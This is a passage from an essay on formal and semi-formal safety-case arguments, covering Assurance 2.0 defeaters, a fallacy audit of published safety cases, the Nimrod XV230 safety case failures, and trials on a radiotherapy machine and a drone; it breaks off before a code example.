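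Some of Haley's industrial partners saw no use in the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the inner one. Haley and colleagues answered that the outer argument provides the assumptions that the inner one has to test. Graydon comments that they did not explain why the outer argument must be formal to do so. The partners may have been impatient, but the interesting risks in this example, such as the dishonest employee, are all in the informal inner argument.

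Rushby's 2010 paper presents formalization as a way to check safety cases developed in GSN or some other method, not as a replacement for readable cases. His 2013 paper adds that communication is more likely to work when readers probe and revise the argument than when they read a document passively. Both points are reasonable, but each creates a practical problem. A company with a readable version and a formal version has to keep the two consistent through years of revisions. And the plant manager who wants a lighter safety cage would probably need somebody else to operate the prover.

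### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method that avoids much of this trouble. The method is formal in two of the three senses people give the word, since it has a fixed syntax and requires deduction, but it leaves the claims in ordinary language. A reader needs only enough logic to follow the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal.

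This style of reasoning is called natural language deductivism. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that the term began as a pejorative, suggesting that people who treat everyday arguments as deductive have misunderstood how people argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride" because they are concerned with assurance arguments, not debate in general. The premises need only be reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion is then no more than that, but each step from premises to conclusion must leave no gap.

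Authors build the argument from five kinds of step:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one subclaim per hazard.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for instance when a claim about a design rests on a claim about its implementation.
- **Concretion** turns a general claim into a more precise one.
- **Calculation** works out one property from others.
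- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to the observations that support it.

Each step usually has a side-claim, which states what would make the step deductive. When an author divides a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the analysts have identified all the hazards and that the subclaims deal with them individually and in combination. (Rushby's imaginary reviewers had to think of asking about simultaneous failures themselves, and the words "in combination" would have prompted them to ask.) The evidence for the side-claim might be that the analysts diligently used a well-accepted method. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the side-claim separate from the subclaims so that reviewers give it the attention it needs.

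Early in a project, the author may not know what the side-claim should be. The 2020 paper suggests a placeholder, "something missing here", which makes the step nominally deductive. No evidence supports the placeholder, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder of unfinished work.

The papers differ on how strict the requirement is. In 2020, steps had to be as deductive as possible and inductive only where "strictly necessary". The main 2024 paper is stricter and treats a step whose subclaims only strongly suggest the parent claim as either fallacious or missing a subclaim. But Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), again allows an author to flag a step as inductive and take special care over it.

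Difficult logic stays outside the argument. If engineers prove that a program meets its specification, the case contains the single claim "source code x satisfies specification y" and cites the proof as evidence. The remaining argument is simple enough that checking its validity means checking the shape of the diagram. The diagram must be connected and have one top claim, with every branch ending in evidence, an assumption, a separately developed case or a doubt that people have decided to accept. A program can check this without interpreting the sentences. Murugesan and colleagues, who work on the software for Assurance 2.0, acknowledge that existing methods mostly check structure and give too little help with what the sentences mean.

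People judge soundness by reading the written justification for each step and deciding whether the subclaims imply the parent claim. Their standard is indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge, which means they must be confident that no remaining doubt would change their decision. Developers and assessors can stop once the argument meets this standard. Small doubts may remain if somebody has identified them and judged the risk. For instance, ten unresolved warnings from a program that analyzes code might be acceptable, while a hundred might not.

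### Separating what was measured from what it means

Assurance 2.0 also requires two steps between a piece of evidence and the claim engineers want it to support. The first establishes "something measured" and the second "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Armoring the fuselage therefore seemed the best way to help planes survive.

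People can measure whether the fuselage has more damage than the engines, but they need to know whether armor on the fuselage will improve survival. Anyone who has to justify armoring the fuselage because it has more damage must explain how damage relates to survival, and may then notice that all the measurements come from planes that survived. Planes can return with many holes in the fuselage, but those with as many holes in the engines presumably did not, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armor where the returning planes had no holes.

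A less dramatic example in the 2020 paper concerns the claim that a system has "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The paper therefore changes the claim to N successive demands without failure and no other failures. In both examples, the improvement comes from stating a claim precisely and asking whether it supports the next one. This supports Rushby's view that an explicit argument exposes hidden assumptions, but it gives less support to his earlier case for theorem provers, because neither improvement required one.

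### A doubt about a light

Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 record disagreement as defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain defeaters with an argument about a newly installed electric light. The top claim is that the light is OK. It has three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, and a side-claim that no other cases need considering. Suppose all four have good support.

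Each claim has one of three values. It is true if it has complete support, false if something has refuted it, and unsupported if neither has happened. The values move up the diagram by these rules:

1. A parent claim is true if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
2. If the subclaims are alternatives, one true subclaim is enough, together with any side-claim. Otherwise the parent is unsupported.
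3. A defeater that is true or unsupported makes the claim it challenges unsupported. A false defeater has no effect.
4. An exact defeater, which states the precise negation of the claim it challenges, gives that claim the opposite value. If the exact defeater is unsupported, so is the claim.

At first the top claim, that the light is OK, is true. A reviewer then attaches an ordinary defeater to the side-claim, objecting that the three cases are not enough. Nobody has investigated the objection yet, so it is unsupported. The side-claim then becomes unsupported by the third rule, and the top claim becomes unsupported by the first.

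The reviewer explains that a light that works today might soon fail because the bulb wears out, the switch fails, or the wiring fails. Any one of these would prove the reviewer right. The engineers respond to the first with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", and their evidence is that the bulb is an LED. The exact defeater is true, so the claim that the bulb will soon wear out is false. Nobody has yet looked into the switch or the wiring, so those two claims are unsupported.

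| Stage | The reviewer's objection | "No other cases need considering" | "The light is OK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | – | True | True |
| The reviewer objects without giving reasons | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The engineers show that the bulb is an LED | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Everyone accepts that the light could soon fail | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

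The top claim has the same value in the last three rows, but the engineers have different work to do. Somebody needs to investigate the objection while it is unsupported, and if it turns out to be true, they need to change the argument and perhaps the light. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest redefining "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time, and then arguing separately about the present and the future.

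### Why a false subclaim does not make its parent false

Under the first rule, a false subclaim never makes its parent claim false. The step establishes only that if the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, and nothing else matters, then the light is OK. Inferring that the light is not OK because the wiring is definitely not OK would be denying the antecedent, the formal fallacy of concluding "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

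In the light bulb example, an LED has a long life, but so could an ordinary bulb labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. If the subclaim that the bulb is an LED fails, we lose one reason to believe the parent claim that it has a long life, but we gain no reason to disbelieve it. Classical logic adds another difficulty because it counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. Once A has failed, the rule therefore gives no information about B.

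An unsupported claim, like a failed proof, leaves open whether the system is safe. If the industrial press had no safety cage, the claim about hands in the drive machinery would be unsupported rather than false, but nobody should operate the press on that basis.

The same caution applies to the reviewer's objection. Even if the engineers went on to refute all three of the reviewer's reasons, showing that the switch and the wiring would last as well, both the objection and the top claim would still be unsupported under the second rule. Refuting three reasons does not show that the objection is wrong, because there could be a fourth. For the objection to count as false, the engineers would have to support its exact negation, that the three original cases are enough. This is the side-claim the reviewer questioned, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that answering a denial with a bare denial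 achieves nothing. The engineers would therefore need new evidence that they had thought of everything, which puts Graydon's relocated induction inside the defeater as well.

The software only tracks how far a defeater's effects spread through the argument. People decide whether the defeater is relevant, because the software does not interpret the objection and would have treated an irrelevant one, such as a complaint about the color of the switch, in the same way. In GSN, people also work out how far the effects spread, so the main difference is that Assurance 2.0 automates this step. That could matter in a case with hundreds of claims, where an unresolved doubt near the bottom is easy to forget.

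### Templates and review questions

Two other groups have looked for ways to use logic without making engineers write it. In the 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Viger and colleagues also support deductive steps. Viger's group thinks formalizing whole safety cases is unrealistic because the results would be too complex to create and understand. It instead formalizes several common ways of dividing a claim into subclaims, proves the conditions under which each is deductive, and turns the results into templates. Engineers can use the templates to write new arguments or to find and repair faults in existing ones.

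A simple example is the inference from a claim about each item on a list to a claim about every item of that kind, which is deductive if the list is complete. A logician has to prove this only once. An engineer who uses the template is then explicitly required to show that the list is complete, and cannot overlook this requirement.

How much the template helps depends on whether the list can be checked against something. If an argument covers every software module in a product, a program can compare the list of modules with the files that went into the product. The template has then moved the uncertainty into a premise that somebody can settle, so Graydon's "merely" seems too harsh. A list of hazards has nothing equivalent to compare it with, so the template ensures that somebody asks whether the list is complete but doesn't make the question easier to answer.

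Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, formalize the logical core of GSN and work out the conditions an argument must meet to be internally consistent. From these conditions they derive questions for people reviewing ordinary natural-language arguments. Reviewers must be able to answer yes to every question before they can believe that the argument is free of inconsistencies.

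For the press, one such question might be whether "operator" refers to the same people in every branch of the argument. If one branch includes the mechanics who change the belts and another excludes them, each branch could be convincing while the whole argument is not. A reviewer can ask this without knowing any logic, which largely answers Graydon's objection about readers, but nothing checks the reviewer's answer. Consistency is also a limited goal, since an argument can be consistent and still omit a hazard.

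### What naming a gap achieves

The light example gives some reason to think that naming a gap is useful even when nobody can prove it closed. The reviewer had a specific sentence to object to, and doing so led to a better definition of "OK". If the argument had been a GSN diagram with no stated reason why the three subclaims were enough, the reviewer could have raised the same objection, but would first have had to guess what the author was assuming.

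A side-claim is a clear improvement over a diagram that leaves the step unexplained. But Graydon's informal pattern already includes the premise that the team searched adequately for hazards, and any reader can ask how the team searched and what it might have missed. Changing "we searched adequately" to "we found everything" makes the conclusion follow deductively, but it gives the reviewer few new questions to ask.

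It also makes the premise harder to believe. For a complicated system, "all hazards have been identified" is quite likely to be false if taken literally, and Bloomfield and colleagues themselves write that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". Reviewers can accept the premise only by reading it more loosely, to mean that any missing hazards would not change the decision. That reading is sensible, and indefeasibility allows it. But "true" in the diagram then means something like "accepted after careful review", and an outsider who hears that the argument is deductive and that all its claims are true could easily think the claims are more certain than that.

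The software's default setting adds to this risk. In Rushby's 2010 scheme, the proof failed until reviewers had signed for each document it needed. In Assurance 2.0, the software treats every step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater, and it accepts any evidence present as showing what was measured, whatever its quality. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer defeaters to check marks because a defeater can record the reason for an objection. This is a fair point, but under this default a complete case that nobody has read gets the same values as one that has passed months of hostile review. Companies should deal with this by keeping a separate record of who reviewed each step.

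In *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, regards expert judgement as inevitable but wants people to use it with much more caution and discipline. Both sides could probably accept this position. A side-claim imposes some discipline on where experts record a judgement but less on how they reach it, since an analyst can write "used a well-accepted method diligently" whether the search was thorough or lazy.

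Assurance 2.0 concedes a good deal to Graydon. It states its claims in plain language, which almost entirely concedes the objection about readers, and it no longer uses a theorem prover for the main argument. It uses formal proof only as evidence, for example that a program meets its specification, and Graydon accepts that engineers can sometimes prove this. The two sides now describe the same facts about the relocated uncertainty but disagree about how much the relocation is worth.

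They still disagree about separate review. Bloomfield and Rushby think people can assess a large case one step at a time if the steps are deductive. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues note that a doubt near the top of an argument can call everything below it into question, because the rest of the case may be supporting the wrong claim. They say no calculation can determine which parts then need to change. Somebody has to understand the argument as a whole, which is much of Graydon's point about the interrupted program.

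The remaining case for formalization rests mostly on the prediction that engineers who must write a side-claim for every step will notice gaps they would otherwise have missed. Rushby found a gap this way, the disconnected paragraph about integrity levels in Holloway's example, but he was an expert in logic working on a one-page argument. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the best ways to raise and manage defeaters still need evaluation, and Rushby had already called for experiments on whether deductive arguments are practical for real systems. The prediction also matters only if working engineers leave such gaps often enough to justify the extra effort.

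## Errors found in real safety arguments

Rushby wrote in 2010 that the value of checking safety arguments by machine depends on whether unsound reasoning is a significant hazard in real ones. He suspected it might be, because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs. Few people have looked for such flaws in real safety arguments. Graydon counted eleven papers that proposed putting the content of arguments into symbols. Only one tried to show that engineers make the errors a prover could catch, and it relied on a single audit.

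### Three safety cases and two reviewers

The 2006 audit appears in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, including Holloway, whose example Rushby formalized. They collected eight publicly available safety arguments from fields such as air traffic, cars, rail and nuclear engineering, and chose three that people could analyze without expert knowledge of the field.

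- **Vertical separation:** Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, wanted to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers read the GSN version of the argument, which filled nine pages.
- **Whole airspace:** a preliminary Eurocontrol study considered how to argue that European airspace would remain as safe under one unified organization. The reviewers read two pages of GSN.
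- **Opalinus Clay:** this argument, 22 pages of bulleted prose, claims that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

Two of the researchers independently read each case, highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which described real fallacies. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

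| Kind of error | Vertical separation | Whole airspace | Opalinus Clay | Total | Flagged by both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons (premises that do not support the claim) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Red herring (a distracting, irrelevant point) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
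| Wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Composition (from the parts to the whole) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **All kinds** | **29** | **14** | **2** | **45** | **8** |

The total of 45 errors makes the arguments look worse than they were, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" are the same inference repeated in the vertical separation case. Counting that inference once leaves 31 errors.

The repetition also explains some of the disagreement between the reviewers. One flagged the inference every time, while the other flagged the first few instances and ignored the rest. But even if the repeated inference is counted only once, just 5 of the 31 errors were found by both reviewers.

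### What formalization would do to these errors

The largest group includes an error that formalization might expose. One claim in the vertical separation case is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. The argument has four premises, but Greenwell and colleagues thought only one was relevant. The other three are that various aspects of the training program have a specification, which does not show that the design is valid.

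To prove the claim with a tool like PVS, an engineer would have to write a rule connecting the premises to it. Let *p1*, *p2* and *p3* be the irrelevant premises and *p4* the relevant one. Two possible rules are:

```
Rule 1:  if p1 and p2 and p3          then valid_design(training)
Rule 2:  if p1 and p2 and p3 and p4   then valid_design(training)
```

Rule 1 is plainly false, and an engineer who had to write it out would probably notice. Rule 2 is only as good as *p4*, although it looks more plausible and its three extra conditions make this dependence harder to see. The prover would accept either rule. Any benefit therefore comes from the engineer rethinking the argument while writing it out, as happened when Rushby noticed the stray paragraph in Holloway's argument.

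Formalization could help more with the inference that occurs 15 times. An engineer could state it once as a general rule, and reviewers could judge it once instead of losing patience after the first few instances. But if they wrongly accept the rule, the prover will apply it all 15 times without flagging the error.

The composition errors would **move**. Both reviewers noticed that the whole-airspace arguments ignore interactions between regions, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. Controllers could follow the safety rules within every region and still break them at a handover. A formal version might contain this rule:

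```
if    for every r in regions, safe(r)
then  safe(airspace)
```

This has almost the same form as Rushby's axiom about hazards, but it overlooks handovers. The error would now be in the axiom, and someone who knows air traffic control would still have to spot it. A side-claim, as in Assurance 2.0, would help somewhat, because a reviewer could ask whether the side-claim covers the borders between regions.

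Symbols could hide errors of language. Both whole-airspace arguments have the top goal "the airspace is safe". Since the study was about preserving the current level of safety, "safe" could mean "no more dangerous than today", but a reader could also take it to mean that the risk is below some fixed limit. This vagueness is easier to see in English than in the formula `safe(airspace)`, which makes the meaning look settled.

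Formalization might instead expose the ambiguity, if a careful translator asks which meaning the author intended and writes down the answer. But translators would probably miss some ambiguities too. In the vertical separation case, each reviewer found two ambiguous passages, but not the same two.

### Two readings of the audit

Advocates of formalization cite the audit as evidence against relying on people. Rushby infers from the differences between the reviewers that human review is "not particularly reliable", and suggests that mechanized support could add precision. Writing about medical devices in 2011, Oleg Sokolsky, Insup Lee and Mats Heimdahl went further, citing the audit to show that logical fallacies are common in assurance cases and claiming that a formal version would capture them.

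Graydon objects that this would require formal fallacies to be common, whereas none of the seven kinds in the audit is strictly formal.

Graydon seems right about what the audit supports. The audit shows that people miss errors, since either reviewer working alone would have found only about 60% of the 45 errors. But a prover would also have missed most of these errors, so the fact that people miss them is a weak argument for provers. Rushby's hope that provers would free reviewers to look for such errors is plausible, but the audit did not measure how the reviewers spent their time.

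Rushby's reading also weakens Graydon's. If reviewers overlook so much, they may have overlooked some formal fallacies too, and Graydon acknowledges that nobody knows how well people spot them. The reviewers used error descriptions from a general textbook that includes formal fallacies, so they could have reported any they found. Greenwell and colleagues excluded most formal fallacies only later, when they drew up their own list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers. They assumed these were unlikely in safety arguments because software can verify purely deductive reasoning. They kept circular reasoning, although neither reviewer had found any.

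A simpler explanation for the lack of formal fallacies may be that GSN diagrams mostly leave "if" connections unstated. A mistake like the one about the intact cage is possible only in an argument that contains an "if", so an author has few chances to commit a formal fallacy in a GSN diagram and would have more if the argument were translated into logic.

Other researchers have tried to automate the search for fallacies. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) starts from the complaint that reviewers work by hand and need expensive expertise.

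### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, a much larger failure, shows what simpler software might catch. On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when fuel that had collected in a bay in the fuselage ignited on a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case for the RAF Nimrod, a Ministry of Defence team completed the third, and the defense firm QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. After Nimrod XV230 was lost, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. In the executive summary of its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

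The UK's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, gives further details in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which uses the Nimrod as a warning. Neither document discusses whether software could have caught the failures, but both describe them in enough detail for a reasonable guess.

| What went wrong | Could a query have flagged it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" | Yes | Software can count hazards by status |
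| The case claimed that the bay had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither | Only with an accurate equipment list for each bay | The claim conflicted with the aircraft |
| The case said that crews used the hot duct only to start the engines, but it also supplied air conditioning in flight | Only with a separate record of how crews used the duct | The claim conflicted with normal practice |
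| The case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours | Only with a link to maintenance records | Those records showed that the estimate was far too optimistic |
| The case missed the risk that fuel from a valve could run back into the bay during air-to-air refueling | No | Nobody had entered this risk |
| The ministry's team rated the fatal fire hazard "tolerable" | No | The entry was complete, but the judgement was wrong |
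| QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' reports without reading them | No | The approval would look the same either way |

The first failure is the best argument for a machine-readable safety case. BAE Systems had left some hazards both open and unclassified, including the fire hazard from the duct (H73). Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were in this state, and gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully, but a simple search of the hazard list would have shown them the problem in seconds, without a theorem prover.

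In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

But a search for unclassified hazards would have flagged H73 only until the ministry's team went through the outstanding hazards and rated it "tolerable". The easiest way to clear such a warning is to fill in the missing field. That was a serious danger here, because Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise: people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years.

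Rushby's 2010 scheme would also have depended on reviewers reading the documents they signed for. Its proof would have failed until they had signed for each one, but people working on the Nimrod safety case signed for documents they had not read.

Software could have caught the three failures in the middle of the table by comparing the safety case with other records, if somebody had connected them. Talking to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would probably have been easier. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the case and that very few people there knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority likewise thinks operators would have corrected the mistake about the duct.

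This gives some support to Graydon's worry about readers. Haddon-Cave wants safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with crews and maintainers playing a major role. He told the engineers that he had seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". If formal notation kept crews from reading the safety case, it could have made the errors about the duct and the missing fire protection harder to find.

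In his speech, Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about diagrams that include the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and only cite the hazard log as support. Software could help by linking the claim to the log and marking the claim as unsupported while any hazard is still open. The claim would then at least match the log, though the log's ratings could still be wrong.

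### How much a few cases can show

The audit shows that published safety arguments can contain many reasoning errors and that two informed reviewers can find quite different ones. It cannot show how common each kind of error is, because the researchers chose three of eight cases for being easy to follow, and two of the three were preliminary documents from the same organization. The reviewers read only the GSN parts of those two, so the surrounding prose may have supplied some of the evidence they thought was missing.

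Three cases are also too few to show that formal fallacies are rare. If half of all safety cases contained one, reviewers who never missed a formal fallacy would still find none in three randomly chosen cases one time in eight. If a third contained one, they would find none about 30% of the time. Graydon's conclusion is therefore best understood to mean that advocates have not shown that the problem exists, rather than that it doesn't exist.

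The Nimrod case is even weaker evidence of how common such errors are, because Haddon-Cave investigated it after a fatal accident. He says many of his criticisms were not new. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that operators relied too much on outside experts to write them, and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. These are mostly failures to investigate or to involve the right people, and checking the argument's logic would not fix them.

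The Military Aviation Authority has since examined safety cases more widely, but its manual does not count errors by kind. Its audits found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying new equipment and bringing it into service. They also found that too many safety cases were just stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claims. A fixed syntax could help with this second fault, since a program can list every document attached to no claim. An author could still clear the list by attaching each document to whichever claim looked closest, much as happened with the training specifications in the vertical separation case.

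## Trials of formalized arguments on real systems

By 2015, researchers had been proposing formal assurance arguments for more than twenty years, and Graydon wanted to know what evidence they had that the idea worked. He searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". One library returned 40,283 results for the second phrase, and he looked at only the first sixty results when a list was that long. He narrowed the results to 72 papers by title and abstract, then to twenty by reading those papers in full.

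Graydon did the selection alone and says that a wider search or a second researcher might have given a more complete list. This limitation hardly affects his account of the kinds of proposal people had made. It matters more for anyone who concludes that no evidence existed, since one good experiment among the search results he never opened would refute that conclusion.

The twenty papers have little in common. One describes a decision aid for doctors judging whether a particular organ is safe to transplant into a particular patient. Another describes adding searchable labels to GSN diagrams, so that an engineer can view only the hazards that are both catastrophic and unlikely. Three papers describe generating arguments automatically from proofs, with aims that narrowed over time. In 2009, Basir and colleagues hoped for a comprehensive safety case covering the program, the logic and the certification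 software. By 2012, the group was generating only the fragments showing that source code meets its formal specification, and joining them to manually written arguments.

Six of the papers claim or imply that checking an argument by machine justifies more confidence in its conclusion, but none offers substantial evidence. Matsuno and Taguchi, for instance, point out that their software would stop an engineer from typing "Railway hazards" where a template calls for a system's name, but they don't show that engineers make this mistake or that a colleague reading the result would miss it. In Graydon's judgement, only Rushby openly treats the benefit as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

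Several groups have tried formalization on real or realistic systems, most of them since the survey. In each trial, the people who invented the method also applied it, and no second team worked on the same system with ordinary methods. Such trials can show that a method is feasible, but not that it is better than spending the same time on careful review. The errors these groups found are still informative, because we can ask what exposed each one.

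### A radiotherapy machine

Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues report the most detailed trial in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (2016). They describe their result as the first formal, machine-checked safety case for a real system. The system is a machine at the University of Washington Medical Center that uses neutrons to treat tumors that resist conventional radiotherapy. It had been in service for over thirty years without a serious treatment error due to the machine or its control system, and its engineers had recently rewritten the control software.

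The safety case covers one property, called prescription safety. During treatment, the beam must turn off if any machine setting moves outside the tolerances in the patient's prescription, unless the operator has overridden the check. The settings include the angle of the treatment couch, the rotation of the gantry that aims the beam, and the positions of forty steel leaves that shape it.

If the couch turns too far, the machine should respond as follows:

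1. A sensor reports the couch's angle to the control software.
2. The software compares the angle with the prescription and sends a message over a private network to an industrial controller.
3. A relay in the controller's program opens, which cuts the current to a coil.
4. The coil's signal opens a hard-wired relay, the particle accelerator loses power, and the beam stops.

The researchers and the hospital's engineers first drew an informal diagram of what each component had to do. The researchers then turned the diagram into a model in Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. Ernst, Grossman and colleagues had chosen Alloy when planning the work on this machine, partly because it let them formalize the critical parts of a design and leave out the rest. The hospital's lead engineer audited the finished model.

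In simplified notation, the model contains statements like this one:

```
if    evidence(plc_checker, relay_2754, coil_1623)
then  whenever relay_2754 is open,
      coil_1623 has no current
```

Here `evidence` names a tool and what it should examine. A program runs the tool, and if the tool reports success, Alloy can use the statement about the relay and the coil. Once all the tools have run, Alloy looks for a sequence of events that is consistent with every accepted statement but leaves the beam on when it should be off.

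The tools differ greatly in strength. One automatically proves properties of the control software. The hard-wired relays appear only in a circuit diagram that software cannot read, so an expert inspects the diagram and writes a dated note explaining why it supports the claim. A simple program then checks that the note exists. Assurance for the relays, which are the last link in the chain and cut the power, therefore depends on much the same kind of signature as Rushby's `good_doc`. Pernsteiner and colleagues say that people still have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

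### What the system model adds

Pernsteiner and colleagues contrast their approach with arguments built from uninterpreted predicates, such as Rushby's `handles(system, h)`. A prover can check that such an argument is valid, but only a person can notice that a premise is missing. Suppose an author writes this rule:

```
if    software_sends_stop_message
and   controller_opens_relay_on_stop_message
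then  beam_turns_off
```

The author has forgotten that the message must first reach the controller. The prover will accept the rule anyway, because it has no information about what happens between the two.

The first version of the radiotherapy case omitted the premise that the network does not drop messages. Components in the Alloy model interacted by exchanging messages, but nothing guaranteed that the network would deliver them. Alloy produced a sequence of events in which the network dropped a message and the machine violated prescription safety. The evidence for that premise is still an expert's review.

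This is a real advance on checking the argument alone, and it partly answers Graydon's objection that a prover cannot determine how elements in the real world interact. Once someone has described the interactions, the software can search through combinations that nobody has considered, but only those the description allows. If the team had modeled sending and receiving as one event, Alloy would have found nothing wrong. The analysis also can't show whether the property being checked is the right one, since a machine that accurately delivers the wrong prescription still satisfies prescription safety.

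The team also used the model to check that the premises did not contradict one another, since a prover can derive anything from contradictory premises. They had Alloy search for three ordinary treatments: one where the beam stays on because every setting is within tolerance, one where the operator overrides the check, and one where the beam shuts off. Alloy found all three, which would have been impossible if the premises were contradictory. The searches took seconds and covered sequences of up to ten events, which the researchers say is enough for every known treatment scenario.

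The whole safety case took about 2,700 lines of code, including 1,964 lines for four specialized checking tools. Running every check took less than an hour on a laptop. When the team realized late in the project that it needed another tool, it built and connected one in less than a day.

These numbers measure code and computer time, not the hours people worked. The team could also draw on an unusual amount of earlier work, including a 200-page requirements document and a 2,100-line formal specification of earlier control software, as well as on engineers who knew the machine well. A team starting with a poorly documented machine would probably need far longer.

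### The flaws in the control software

The project exposed two safety-critical defects in the new control software, and the circumstances of each affect how much credit the method deserves.

One concerned the gantry, whose angle sensor reads from slightly below 0 to slightly above 360 degrees. The programmers therefore wanted the software to treat 0 and 360 as the same angle. Because of an arithmetic error, it treated any two angles equally far from 180 as the same. A gantry at 200 degrees would satisfy a prescription for 160, so the beam could have stayed on while aimed from the wrong direction.

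The hospital's engineers had already found this defect early in the software's first production run. They told the researchers that the code had a bug involving the gantry angle but gave no other details. The program verifier then produced a reading and prescription that triggered the bug, and the researchers traced the cause. This shows that the method can find such a defect, although the researchers knew there was one to find.

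Nobody had known about the other defect. The control software uses a library operation that keeps part of a list and sets the rest to zero. According to the documentation, the part it keeps includes the last position specified, but the installed version left that position out, and the control software gave correct results only because of this mistake. No patient was yet in danger, but a routine upgrade to a corrected library could have changed that, because several calculations would have gone wrong, including one that helps the controller decide whether to stop the beam. The verifier detected the defect because the researchers had built it to follow the documentation.

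A much simpler tool, with only 57 lines of its own code, looked for references to data records that did not exist and reported 59. Three came from a misspelled name that would have prevented the operator from learning about certain errors, and the engineers fixed them promptly. Another three were harmless leftovers, and the remaining 53 pointed to records that existed on a separate installation.

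The researchers also found a mistake in their own safety case. The safety case included the claim that when the couch was at an invalid angle, the control software would open a particular relay in the controller, and the controller would then open the relay that triggers the shutdown. When somebody looked up the first relay's number to connect this claim to evidence, they found that the relay did not exist. The control software combines the couch check with other checks and sends the controller only the result. Alloy had not detected the error because a model can be consistent without matching the real system.

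### Clarissa and the drone

Clarissa, a project in a program run by the US military research agency DARPA, takes a less demanding approach. In its method, the one that could flag the conflict over Tim's minor accident, claims stay in ordinary language and authors only add labels. Rushby is one of the project's researchers, but by 2023 the group had moved some way from his early proposals. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)*, call fully formal notations "impractical" for assurance arguments.

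In the resulting logic program, evidence becomes facts, the steps of the argument become rules, and defeaters become constraints. A solver called s(CASP) starts from the top claim and works backwards to the facts. If it succeeds, it prints an explanation of why the claim follows. If it fails, the user can run it on the opposite claim to get an explanation of why the proof failed.

The main example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone system, on autonomous surveillance missions. Murugesan and colleagues describe six kinds of check:

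| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Justification | A claim lacks support, or somebody has challenged it and received no answer |
| Consistency | One claim says that the software has no vulnerabilities, and another that it has residual security risks |
| Adequacy | The case claims that testing met the aviation guidelines but omits one of the test results they require |
| Completeness | The security assessment is on the list of assessments, but nothing says that anyone finished it |
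| Use of templates | An engineer applies a reusable argument to the wrong type of object, or leaves out evidence it requires |
| Compatibility of templates | One reusable argument assumes a different level of criticality from another |

Most of these checks go beyond the shape of the diagram, but people have to supply the meanings. To a solver, "good driver" and "bad driver" are just two unrelated symbols, as Murugesan and colleagues noted in 2023. It can detect a conflict only after somebody has written a rule that nobody can be both:

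```
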